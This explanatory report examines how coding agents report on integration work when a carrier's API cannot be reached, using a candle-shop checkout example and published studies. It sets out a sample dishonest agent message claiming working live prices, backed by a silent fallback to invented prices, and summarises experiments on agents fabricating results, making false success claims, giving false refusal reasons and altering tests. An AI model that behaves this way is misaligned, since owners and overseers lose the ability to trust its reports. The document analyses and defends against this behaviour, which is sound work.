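# Honest agent responses when an external service cannot be reached

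## The unreachable service and the three possible responses

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and calls tools over many steps to carry out a software task. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied three leading agents, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They distinguished them from older code-completion tools by their autonomy, since an agent breaks a goal into steps, runs code and revises its own output with little human help. The model runs within a harness, a program that gives it tools and instructions and determines when a task counts as finished. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes this process for Codex. The harness copies the project into a container and runs a setup script, then the model runs terminal commands in a loop, and at the end the user gets an answer and a list of changed lines.

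Much of the software that people ask agents to write must connect over a network to an external service, a system run by someone else, such as a payment processor or shipping carrier. Most of these services require credentials (a key, token or login). Without them, an agent can still write the code from the provider's public documentation, but it cannot perform a live test, in which the code exchanges messages with the real service.

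An agent that cannot reach an external service has three honest options. It can stop and ask for what it lacks. It can deliver untested integration code, which is written for the real service but has never exchanged a message with it, and label it as untested. Or it can deliver a clearly labeled simulated client, software that the application calls as if it were the live service but that returns made-up answers, along with instructions for switching to the real service.

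### Why the service is out of reach

The obstacles differ mainly in who can remove them, and that decides how long the user has to wait.

A missing key is the easiest case if the user can get one without help. USPS, the American postal service, has developers register an application, authorize it in a customer portal, and exchange its key and secret for a token to send with every request. Default access includes domestic prices, at 60 calls an hour. A busy checkout would exceed that limit, and its owner would have to submit a form to raise it.

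A user may also hold a key that the agent never sees. OpenAI removes stored secrets from a Codex cloud task before the agent starts, but leaves ordinary environment variables in place. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* advises against adding API keys to Claude Code's cloud environments because anyone who uses the environment can read them. Each Claude Code cloud session copies its settings only at startup, so a key that the user adds midway is available only in new sessions. GitHub, by contrast, gives Copilot's cloud agent its own secrets store. Even saved keys may not reach the agent. One Cursor user reported in the forum post *Cloud Agent environment secrets exist but are never injected into the VM* that every new agent listed none of the keys the user had saved.

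Registration takes longer when the provider has to act. According to the help pages of TrackShip, a shipment-tracking company, FedEx gives developers test credentials as soon as they create a project, but provides the production key only after further steps. For one address-data product, USPS lists the licence as "Pending" until all parties, including USPS, have signed. Users can't speed this up by changing a setting.

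A blocked network is usually a vendor's default. Codex cloud tasks run with the internet off once the agent takes over, because a web page or bug report can carry hidden instructions that lead an agent to leak code or secrets. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example. The user can open access to every domain or to a list of domains. OpenAI's ready-made list and Anthropic's default list both cover package registries and code hosts but no shipping carrier. Codex users can also limit the agent to requests that only read data, which would block a price request if the carrier expects it as a POST, the request type that sends data to a server. When the agent runs on the user's own machine, the default sandbox mode described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also keeps the network off.

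GitHub runs Copilot behind a firewall. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed set of changes) with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A repository administrator can then allow the address, unless the organization's owners have reserved that right. An employee may therefore have to wait for a colleague to change a setting that a sole trader could change alone.

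A private company network is harder to open from outside. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes a test repository whose software needs a package from a server that answers only inside the company. The software needs this package before it can run, unlike a service that it calls afterwards, but the remedy is the same. Someone with authority over the network has to let the agent in or run it inside. Another of Matter's repositories depends on a vendor server whose security certificate ordinary computers do not trust, so the download fails until somebody installs the vendor's certificate.

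During an outage, nobody at the shop can do anything except wait. Some outages are scheduled. A notice above FedEx's *Introducing the new Virtualized Sandbox* (2023) announced that the developer portal, where developers get their keys, would be down for two hours on a January evening in 2025.

These obstacles can also hide one another. If a firewall blocks a request, the request never reaches the carrier, which would have rejected it for lacking a key. If the agent reports only the firewall error, the user will open the network and the request will fail again because the key is still missing.

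### Stubs, mocks, fakes and test modes

Programmers replaced unreachable services long before there were coding agents, mostly inside automated tests. They have several names for the replacements:

- A stub returns a fixed answer that the programmer chose in advance.
- A mock checks how the rest of the code calls it, for instance how many times and with what values.
- A fake is a small working imitation with rules of its own. The Clean Code Blog (2014) gives a login checker that admits anyone whose name is Bob, and counts simulators as fakes.
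- A provider test mode is the provider's own practice system, which the real client calls over the network with test credentials.

In Python, for a carrier that quotes delivery prices, they might look like this:

```python
# Stub: one fixed answer for every parcel
class StubCarrier:
    def price(self, postcode, kg):
        return 7.50

# Mock: a check on how the shop calls the carrier
carrier = Mock()
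carrier.price.return_value = 7.50
show_checkout(basket, carrier)
carrier.price.assert_called_once_with("60601", 2)

# Fake: a working imitation with invented rules
class FakeCarrier:
    def price(self, postcode, kg):
        if kg > 30:
            raise ParcelTooHeavy()
        return 5.00 + 1.25 * kg

# Provider test mode: the real client, the carrier's test system
carrier = CarrierClient(host=TEST_HOST, token=TEST_TOKEN)
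```

Developers often use "mock" for any kind of test double, as Hora and Robbes note, and a terminology table in *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* lists authors who call a stub a fake, a dummy or a mock. An agent that reports "I mocked the carrier" therefore tells the user little about what replaced the real service. This report uses the neutral term "stand-in" for anything that replaces the real service or package, whether or not the agent discloses it. Matter's examples range from stub modules to an invented secret.

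The value of a stand-in depends on its fidelity, which Trenk and Bly define in *Test Doubles*, a book chapter on practice at Google, as how closely its behaviour resembles that of the real implementation. Fidelity can be high in one respect and absent in another, so the fake above could reproduce the carrier's message format perfectly while returning only invented prices. Trenk and Bly also define a fake as unsuitable for production. This causes no trouble in a test suite, which customers never use, but a simulated client is part of the application itself, and changing one setting could expose customers to it.

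A provider's test mode is of limited use for checking delivery prices. It needs credentials and a network route, so an agent with neither cannot use it. FedEx's *API Sandbox Virtualization Customer Education* explains that the company's test system returns the same predefined rate whatever addresses the developer sends, with an alert marking the reply as virtual. Shippo's *Sandbox testing* likewise warns that test tokens have limitations in retrieving real rates. A successful test run can therefore show that the login works and that the code can read a reply, but not that a parcel to Chicago costs what the checkout page displays.

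### The delivery-price example

A candle shop owner who does not read code asks a coding agent to show a carrier's live delivery prices at checkout. The project folder contains the carrier's public documentation, which covers the format of requests and replies but not the prices this shop would pay. The agent has no API key, and the network settings block the carrier's address.

If the agent stops and asks, the owner receives something like this:

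> I have not connected the checkout to the carrier, and I have changed no files. The carrier requires a key, and I found none in the project or in this environment. The network settings here also blocked my request to the carrier's address. Could you create an application in the carrier's developer portal, save its key and secret in this environment's settings, and add the carrier's domain to the allowed list? If the carrier offers a test key, I suggest using that first, since other people with access to this environment may be able to read the key.

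Some harnesses provide an escalation tool that the agent can use to report that a task cannot be done as given. In others, the agent reports this in its final message.

If the agent delivers untested integration code:

> I have written the code that requests a price from the carrier and shows it at checkout. It has never connected to the carrier, because I have no key and the network settings block the address. My tests pass, but they use the sample reply from the carrier's documentation. I could not check whether the login works or whether your account returns prices in dollars. For now, the checkout page shows "Delivery price unavailable". Once you have a key and have allowed the carrier's domain, you can run `try_carrier.py` to request one real price and print it.

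If it delivers a labelled simulated client:

> The checkout page now shows delivery prices, but I invented them. I have no key for the carrier and the network settings block its address, so I built a simulated carrier that charges $5.00 plus $1.25 per kilogram. Every price is labelled "SIMULATED PRICE". I also wrote the client for the real carrier but have never run it against the carrier's service. To switch over, you'll need to add your key, allow the carrier's domain and change `CARRIER_MODE` from `simulated` to `live`. I suggest then comparing one price with the carrier's own website before you open the shop.

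This version includes the real client from the previous one, because the switching instructions would not work without it. Unlike the previous version, it also gives the owner a page they can click through today.

The dishonest response is the shortest of the four:

> Live delivery prices now work at checkout. I connected the shop to the carrier, and all 12 tests pass. A 2 kg parcel to Chicago costs $7.50.

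Behind it sits code like this:

```python
def delivery_price(postcode, kg):
    try:
        return carrier.price(postcode, kg)
    except Exception:
        return 5.00 + 1.25 * kg
```

The last line is a silent fallback, which switches to made-up data when the real call fails and doesn't report the switch. The message accompanying it is a false success, a claim that the agent did or checked something when it had not. The formula is the same as in the simulated client, including the $7.50, so the two differ only in disclosure and labelling. The tests pass because the fallback always supplies a number, and a harness that counts passing tests as a finished task would accept the work. Adding a key later doesn't fix the problem. During the carrier's next outage the shop would again charge invented prices, and if the carrier bills $11.20 for that parcel, the owner loses $3.70 without seeing an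 error. Agents do misreport failures like this, and they build undisclosed stand-ins often enough that Matter devotes a set of experiments to them.

| Response | Files the owner holds | Evidence about the carrier | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | The shop as it was before | Two named obstacles | Get a key, open the network, start the agent again |
| Untested integration code | Real client, tests on the sample reply, a one-price script | Agreement with the documentation; no live test | Get a key, open the network, run the script, fix what breaks |
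| Labelled simulated client | Real client, simulated carrier, a switch between them | A page that works with invented prices; no live test | Try the page, get a key, open the network, switch over, compare one price |
| Invented prices reported as live | Real client with a silent fallback | None, though the message claims a working connection | None that the owner knows of |

### Preference and judgement

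The honest responses can be compared by which one users prefer and by which one leaves users best able to judge what works. The second comparison is about calibration, the match between how confident a person is that something works and how often such things do work. An owner who feels 90% sure about each of ten features is well calibrated if nine of them work.

The answers may differ because people usually form a preference when the work arrives, but that judgement isn't tested until they ship the first real parcel. When the work arrives, a page full of prices is more pleasant to receive than a request to register with a carrier, which is a chore. The owner might well like the dishonest message most at that point, since it contains no request for work and no admission of a gap, and a rating given that day would not reflect the $3.70.

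Judging the responses by calibration alone can mislead in the opposite direction. The owner whose agent stopped and asked correctly believes that nothing works yet, but hasn't learned whether the checkout page can handle an overweight parcel. The owner with the simulated client can find that out within minutes, but may stop noticing the label after a week of looking at plausible prices. The cause of the blockage also matters, because stopping causes little delay when the owner only needs to create a key in the carrier's portal, but much more when the carrier must first countersign a form.

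## What an honest report of a failed connection must say

A shop owner who does not read code learns about the new checkout mostly from the agent's final message. That message is honest if every claim in it rests on something the agent observed and it omits nothing that would change the owner's view of what works. If a firewall blocked the agent's only request to the carrier, the agent cannot honestly claim to have connected the shop, or use true statements to let the owner believe it did.

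The agent's observations are the file contents, command output and error messages it received while it worked. A claim can be true even if these observations don't support it. If the invented formula happens to match the carrier's real price for a parcel to Chicago, "$7.50" is correct, but the agent had no grounds for it, and the formula will probably give the wrong price for the next parcel. The observations can also support a false claim, as when a tool returns half a table that looks complete.

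OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a similar pair of requirements. OpenAI tells models not to mislead users by commission, which means intentionally making an untrue statement, or by omission, which means deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The definition above leaves out intent because the owner can't inspect an agent's motives and loses the same $3.70 either way, and because the experiments on this question score what models wrote.

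### Four ways to misreport a failure

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unsupported claim. The first is false success, such as "Live delivery prices now work at checkout." The second is fabricated detail, which is concrete content that the agent could only have learned from evidence it never received, such as the price to Chicago. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent might admit that it never reached the carrier but still describe the account's two-day express rate.

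Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, add two responses that look more careful. One is a hedged answer, which gives a value with a warning that it may be unreliable: "Delivery to Chicago is probably about $7.50, though I could not confirm that." They leave hedged answers out of their dishonesty rate, which seems too lenient for an invented price, because "could not confirm" suggests that the number came from somewhere. In the message with the labelled simulated client, the agent admits that it made the number up. Zhu and colleagues list hedged numerical guesses among their edge cases and note that such guesses still require the missing evidence. Sethi and colleagues found only one hedged answer in 5,111 responses.

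An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as "I am not permitted to access carrier pricing" when the agent only lacked a key. No invented price reaches the checkout, but the owner now believes a rule forbids access and has no reason to get the key. Some refusals that sound like excuses are accurate, so the label needs care. "The network settings here block the carrier" is a faithful reason if they do. Of the 1,024 test questions Sethi and colleagues wrote, 336 asked for something the available tool did not offer, so a model that declined for that reason was right. The AI model that graded the answers still marked some of those refusals as unfaithful, and a human who checked ten of them disagreed with the grader on all ten. On the remaining questions, unfaithful refusals made up less than 2% of responses under the prompts Sethi and colleagues wrote themselves,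 and fabrications were far more common.

### True sentences that mislead

The first half of the definition allows the agent to report "All 12 tests pass" because the agent observed it. But in the dishonest delivery-price response, the tests reached only the silent fallback, never the carrier. An owner who reads that the tests pass will reasonably conclude that somebody has checked the prices. This is worse if the agent built the fallback in order to pass the tests. Adding "and none of them contacts the carrier" to the report prevents the owner's mistake.

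When an agent writes "The integration should work once you add your key," it is making a prediction that nothing it has seen can confirm or refute. People say "should work" both about code they have run under similar conditions and about code they have never run, so the owner can't tell which the agent means. An honest report gives the grounds for the prediction: "I wrote this from the carrier's documentation and have never run it against the carrier." Adding "should work" to that tells the owner very little. A narrower prediction can still help, for example that the request matches the documented format, so the first problem to expect is the login.

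The definition is harder to apply to a buried disclosure. Suppose the agent's summary runs to fourteen bullet points and the eleventh reads "Added fallback rate calculation for resilience." The sentence is true, and the agent literally left nothing out. But many owners won't read that far, and those who do still won't learn that the shop will charge invented prices. OpenAI's rule covers where the disclosure should go. When the details are extensive, the model should "summarize the key points up front" and offer the full account on request. A workable test is whether an owner who stopped after two sentences would be wrong about whether the prices are real. A confident closing line may also undo a caveat that the agent placed correctly at the top.

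The opposite mistake is to attach a warning to everything. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback. An honest report needs only the caveats that bear on what works. A reader will notice "these prices are invented" more easily if it isn't next to a warning that the agent guessed the button colour.

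### How far the published rules reach

OpenAI's honesty rule is a default that explicit instructions from the user or the product's developer can override, but implicit ones cannot. The owner obviously wants a finished checkout, but that does not entitle an agent to say the checkout is finished when it isn't. OpenAI also wants the model to account for the side effects of its actions, "particularly those not clearly implied by the original request". A simulated carrier fits that description because someone who asked for live prices would not expect to find one in the shop's code.

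According to the release notes, OpenAI's August 2026 revision of the document added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for live prices can rest on such a premise, since the owner may assume that the agent has everything it needs to connect.

These documents describe the behaviour OpenAI intends, so they are weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It has assembled 596 prompts to measure how closely models follow the Spec. The prompts currently focus on simple, everyday scenarios, and OpenAI plans to add harder, more realistic ones. A good score on them would be weak evidence of what a coding agent does when it has spent an hour on a checkout and then finds the carrier's address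 blocked. The academic experiments come closer to that situation, but none reproduces it.

### When the agent can see that the connection failed

To measure reporting separately from an agent's skill at choosing tools or recovering from errors, Zhu and colleagues fixed the failure in advance. Each of their 100 tasks consists of the user's request, the output of the failed tool, the evidence that would justify a claim of completion, a feasible way to recover, and the partial help that remains possible. The model receives only the request and the failed output. The human grader also sees the evidence requirements and the permitted help, and marks a claim as unsupported if it depends on evidence missing from the tool output.

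In the delivery-price example, the observed failure would be the firewall error and the lack of a key. The missing evidence would be a reply from the carrier with a price for this shop's account. Any sentence that depends on such a reply is unsupported, and the grader can tell this without knowing what the carrier charges. The agent can still help by writing the client from the documentation.

The tasks cover failed retrieval, missing attachments, code that would not run, denied permissions and out-of-date data, with 20 of each kind. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, producing 3,600 responses. The baseline instructions asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second set added a transparency instruction, which forbade unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the limitation and suggest a next step. The third, which Zhu and colleagues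 call an evidence contract, required the model to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Share of responses | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The plain instruction helped some models much more than others. It cut the false success rate from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2.0%. A harness developer whose users can switch between models would therefore do better with the fields than with a general request for honesty.

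Honesty made the answers more useful on these tasks. Part of the reason may be that when a task is blocked, the user needs to know what went wrong and what to do next, and a model that pretends to have finished has no reason to explain either.

The 22.8% figure is a poor guide to ordinary requests, because the errors clustered in two kinds of prompt. Zhu and colleagues break the results down by prompt type for the three models they tested first, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3. At baseline, false success reached 85.0% on prompts that forced a choice and was also common on prompts that pressed the model to conceal the failure. It was near zero on neutral prompts, urgent prompts and prompts with an expected answer. Each kind of prompt made up a fifth of the tasks, so forced choices account for 17 percentage points of these models' overall rate of 28.5%, and requests for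 concealment account for nearly all the rest.

An owner's simple request for live delivery prices resembles the neutral condition. "Which is cheaper to Chicago, ground or express? Just pick one" is a forced choice, and an agent with no prices can only answer honestly by declining to pick. Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for different kinds of prompt, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the gap.

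A user who tells an agent not to mention failures has in a sense given up the right to hear about them, and OpenAI's rule lets explicit instructions override the default. But the user gave that instruction without knowing what would fail, and the message may reach a client or business partner who never agreed to it and could be misled. Zhu and colleagues score an unsupported claim as a violation even when the user asked for concealment, which is more useful for judging what a reader can rely on.

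### The four fields for the delivery-price example

If the agent has delivered untested integration code, the fields might read:

> The checkout is not connected to the carrier. I have written the code, but it has never exchanged a message with the carrier. I found no carrier key in the project or in this environment, and the network settings blocked my request to the carrier's address. All 12 tests pass, but they use the sample reply from the carrier's documentation. I do not know whether the login works, whether your account returns prices in dollars, or what any parcel costs. To connect the checkout, you would need to create a key in the carrier's developer portal, save it in this environment's settings and allow the carrier's domain. You could then run `try_carrier.py` to request one real price.

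The evidence field lists the missing key and the blocked network separately because one can hide the other. It is also the hardest field to fill in dishonestly. An agent that has written "Live delivery prices now work" under STATUS must then give evidence, and it has only tests that ran entirely inside the container. It could still lie, but it would have to invent an observation, whereas in free prose it could skip the evidence and move on to the next feature.

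An agent that used a labelled simulated client would have to write under EVIDENCE that its own formula produced every price on the page. "The checkout page displays prices" is also an observation, but alone it would mislead the owner, just as the test results did.

The evidence field may have lowered the error rates, but Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the decision rules and the layout all at once, so they cannot separate the effects. A larger gap is that every tool in the experiment failed. A model that always wrote "not verified" would have scored very well, so the results don't show whether the four fields would make an agent deny a connection that did work. That error would also harm the shop owner, who might spend an afternoon looking for a fault in a working checkout.

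The study also has smaller limitations. The graders could often recognise the four-field format and so guess which instructions the model had received, and Zhu and colleagues don't report checking one grader against another. The tasks are synthetic, in English and mostly a single step long. Three of the six models were added only after the first three had produced their results, although the three sets of instructions ranked in the same order. False success was 21.9 percentage points lower with the four fields than at baseline (95% interval 16.2 to 28.0), so the four fields almost certainly reduce it on tasks like these.

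### When the failure looks like a success

Zhu and colleagues always showed the model that something had gone wrong, while Sethi and colleagues varied this. They wrote questions that only a tool could answer, such as a bank balance or the stock level of a product, forced the model to call the tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. In two of the eight kinds of failure, a server error and a timeout, the tool's reply had the status "error". In the other six, the status was "ok", but the value was redacted, corrupted, out of date, missing from the expected field, empty or cut off.

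The main results come from one older model, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, on the 688 questions that the tool could in principle have answered. The system prompt resembled one that a company might deploy and instructed the model to base its answer on the tool's output. Fabrications and unfaithful refusals together made up 14.10% of responses. The rate was 0.0% when the tool returned an error, 45.3% when it returned "ok" with a redacted value, and 23.3% for corrupted values.

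The 45.3% fabrication rate is an upper limit on how often the model produced a believable falsehood. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication if the model invents a value, but also if it passes on the unusable one, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" A customer who reads that will suspect a fault, but won't suspect one from an invented balance such as "$4,182.30."

The 0.0% is encouraging for the candle shop, where the firewall and the missing key both produce visible errors. It also fits the near-zero rates Zhu and colleagues found on neutral prompts. But a model that looks up a bank balance can do little after an error except report it. A coding agent has a folder of files, a documented sample reply and a checkout page to finish, so it has far more material for building something that looks like success.

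Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents more of that material. Four agents worked through 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, while the experimenters introduced nine kinds of fault. Each task had a known correct answer and another route to it. This table shows how the 2,100 runs with faults ended:

| Fault | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
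|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned as a success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Authentication refused | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or address not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
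| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Refused authentication is the closest match to a missing carrier key, and it led to fabrication in 13.2% of runs, against 38.3% for partial data. The network error resembles a firewall less than its name suggests, because half of the retries succeeded, whereas a firewall keeps blocking until somebody changes the setting. The "honest failure" column also somewhat overcounts honest reports, because Kaynar and colleagues included runs that produced no answer at all.

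Visible errors led to some fabrication here, unlike in the bank-balance test. The two tests used different agents, which probably explains part of the difference. In a follow-up, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with misleading partial data and in none with an explicit denial. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial, so the denial made little difference.

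Incomplete data is probably more harmful when the agent cannot tell that something is missing, which would explain why the two studies seem to disagree about it. A cut-off reply was the least harmful of the six disguised failures for Sethi and colleagues, at 3.5%, while partial data was the most harmful fault for Kaynar and colleagues. In the bank-balance test, the cut removed the value the user had asked for, and the model could tell it was missing. In the multi-step tasks, the agent might receive half the rows of a sales table with no sign that the others existed. One agent reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000 when the answer was $48,750.

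Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts damaged data the first time it sees it and bases its answer on that data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. A carrier could cause the same problem by returning only ground prices because the shop's account lacks express. The agent would see a successful reply with real prices and might tell the owner that checkout offers every delivery option. It would be safer to say "The carrier returned two services, both ground," which describes what came back and lets the owner notice that express is missing.

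### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues also looked for an instruction that would reduce dishonest answers. The best one required the model to print a single line before its answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and listed what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The dishonesty rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Across the 688 questions, 92 responses changed from dishonest to honest, and one changed from honest to dishonest.

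Other instructions also told the model to check the tool's output but gave it no status to declare, and they left the rate at 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering, which may also be part of why Zhu and colleagues' STATUS field worked. They read the standard prompts of nine widely available agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the prompt of one of these, CrewAI, cut dishonesty from 28.29% to 6.09% on a held-out half of the subject areas, which still leaves about one response in sixteen dishonest.

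A harness can read the status line automatically and refuse to mark a task as finished when it finds FAILED. More than 99% of the responses that declared a failure were honest, while nearly half of those without the line contained fabrications, so a missing line is also a warning sign. A correct line doesn't guarantee that the rest of the response is true, however. Sethi and colleagues saw responses with a correct FAILED at the top and a false excuse underneath. Their test also shares the main weakness of the four-field experiment, which is that every tool call failed, so the results don't show how often the line would produce a false alarm.

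A general instruction to be honest helped less than the status line. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause that told agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value. Fabrication after refused authentication fell from 13% to 7%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed. The status line probably worked better because a redacted placeholder is easy to recognise once the prompt has mentioned it, while it is harder to tell that half of a sales table is missing.

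Kaynar and colleagues also tried a second, stronger model as a monitor, combined with code that checked whether the main values in the answer appeared in any tool output. This comes close to automating the first half of the definition, and it would stop an agent that quoted "$7.50" without having received a price. The overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data it fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows is still based on rows the agent received.

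That check would also miss the silent fallback in the delivery-price example. Suppose a month later the owner asks a fresh agent what delivery to Chicago costs. The agent calls `delivery_price`, receives 7.50 and no error, and reports that price. Its claim matches the tool output, but because the function suppressed the error, the agent can't tell that the connection failed. If the first agent had let the function fail and shown "Delivery price unavailable" at checkout, the second agent would have seen the failure and could have reported it.

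## Stopping to ask for credentials

An agent that stops when it finds no carrier key doesn't leave an invented price in the shop's code that a customer or a later agent could mistake for a real one. The owner still has to do something before the checkout can work, and a vague request makes that harder. "I need API access to continue" is honest, but an owner who doesn't read code can't tell from it which key to get, where to get it or what to do with it.

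### What a good request contains

A good request covers what is missing, what the agent tried, the narrowest permission that would be enough, a safe place to put the key, and what the agent can do in the meantime. For the candle shop it might read:

> I can't connect the checkout to the carrier yet. I need a carrier key, and this environment needs permission to reach the carrier's address. I looked for a key in the project folder and in the environment's settings and found none. I also sent the carrier one request without a key, and the firewall blocked it. If the carrier's developer portal lets you choose what the key can do, could you limit it to price quotes? The checkout doesn't need to buy labels or see past shipments. Could you also save the key on the secrets page of this environment's settings instead of pasting it into this chat? Meanwhile I'll build the checkout layout and the parcel-weight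 calculation, which don't need the carrier.

If the agent reports what it tried, the owner can catch a mistake, such as a key that sits in a different project. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, built an escalation tool that requires this account. Its four required fields are the kind of problem, the agent's assessment of it, the approaches the agent tried, and a recommendation for the reader. Agents filed 154 reports through the tool, and 153 named the actual defect. Gomez's tasks needed no credentials, so a form for the candle shop would also need fields for the permission and for where to put the key.

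An agent should also check whether it can fix the problem itself. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected error messages from 150 widely used servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside services. The messages for credential errors suggested 67 next steps, 62 of which were a configuration change, a visit to a web page or a terminal command. An agent that can only call the server's own tools can't do any of those, so it is often right to ask. But in 12 cases the server also offered a tool that could have made the repair.

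Xu and Wu then tested how agents respond in that situation by making a login expire mid-task. The agent still had a login tool and the credentials it had already used in the conversation. When the error message gave only the cause, five OpenAI models recovered in 82% of trials on average. When the message also suggested a terminal command, which the agents could not run, the average fell to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, and in 48 of its 68 failed trials its final message left the repair to the user. Such a request is honest, but it asks the user to fix something the agent could have fixed in two calls.

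Using the login tool was a legitimate repair because the user had already supplied those credentials for that service. If the agent had instead found a carrier key in another project on the same computer, it should have mentioned the key and asked before using it, because the owner may have created it for another purpose.

The key's permissions matter because the key will probably keep working after the task ends. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a review of five incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials, lists over-broad scope, where a key allows far more than the task requires and lasts far longer, as one of four kinds of failure. A key that can only fetch prices limits what a faulty checkout can do, while one that can also buy labels could let it spend the owner's money. If a carrier offers only an all-purpose key, the agent should say so and suggest a test key for the first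 attempt.

### Where the key should go

A key pasted into the chat becomes part of the conversation, which the harness sends to the model and usually stores. The agent may then copy the key into a file or a command. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) ranks eight threats to keys in agent systems by multiplying likelihood by impact. These scores are judgements, not measured probabilities. A secret pasted into the prompt scores 25, the joint highest. The score falls to 4 if a vault, a program outside the model, holds the key and adds it to outgoing requests. For a key that grants too much access, a vault lowers the score only from 20 to 15, because the agent can still misuse that access without seeing the key.

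Saving the key in a project file isn't safe either, since the owner may later publish the folder. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. MCP configuration files alone contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 still worked. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens that work for anyone who holds them. Only 8.5% use OAuth, which lets the user sign in and grant an application limited access.

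The right place to store a key depends on the harness, so "add the key to your environment" is poor advice unless the agent knows how that environment treats secrets. An agent couldn't use a key stored in Codex's secrets, and a Claude Code cloud environment would expose the key to its other users. GitHub's separate secrets store for its cloud agent comes closer to what the owner needs.

If there is no suitable store, the owner can keep the key and run the live test themselves. The agent writes `try_carrier.py` so that it prompts for the key at startup, requests one price and prints the result. The owner pastes only the result into the chat, so the agent never receives the key. The script must keep the key out of its error messages, because people tend to paste those in full. If the owner has already pasted a key, the agent should avoid repeating it and recommend that the owner revoke it and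 create another.

### When to wait for an answer

Asking for credentials and waiting for them are separate decisions. The request takes the owner a minute or two to read, and the sooner the agent asks, the sooner the owner can start on the carrier's registration form. Waiting means leaving the blocked work alone until the owner replies. After asking, the agent can carry on with the checkout layout, which doesn't depend on the carrier. It can also keep working on the carrier client from the documentation, but then it risks building on a mistake.

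For work that does depend on the carrier, the agent should wait if

*p* × *C* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that work done without the live service will fail when someone connects it, *C* is the extra cost of discovering that failure late, and *D* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the client will fail against the real carrier, and finding out late would add 4 hours of rework. Carrying on therefore adds an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours, or 72 minutes. If the owner is at the desk and can create a key in 10 minutes, the agent should wait, which saves about an hour on average. If the owner has gone to bed and won't reply for 8 hours, the agent should ask for the key and carry on without it.

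These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how far off the estimates can be before the answer changes. Waiting 10 minutes is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is above about 4%, but waiting 8 hours wouldn't be worthwhile even if failure were certain, because failure would waste only 4 hours.

A long delay can do little harm. If the shop doesn't open until next month, waiting overnight barely affects the owner. An hour of the agent's rework may also matter less than ten minutes of the owner's attention, so the two sides of the rule need a common unit, such as money.

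The cost of finding a fault late depends heavily on whether the agent said the client was untested. If it did, the owner will probably find the fault in the first live test. If it instead hid a fallback in the client, customers will be using the checkout before anyone looks, and a loss of $3.70 a parcel comes to $740 after 200 parcels. Carrying on is therefore cheap only if the agent is honest about what it built.

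Waiting for a credential also makes sense only if the credential could reveal the failure in question. A FedEx test key, for instance, could reveal a faulty login but not a wrong price. If prices are the main worry, the agent should ask for a production key or not wait long for a test key.

### When the agent cannot get what it needs

This rule is useful only if agents stop when they should. Matter tested that with four repositories, each of which needs a package that the agent can't legitimately obtain. One package is on a private server for which the agent has no login, which is the closest match to a missing carrier key. Another is available only through the vendor's own channel, for example after registration. The other two are the packages behind the company network and the untrusted certificate. The tests can't pass without the package, so if they pass, the agent must have built a stand-in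 or altered the tests.

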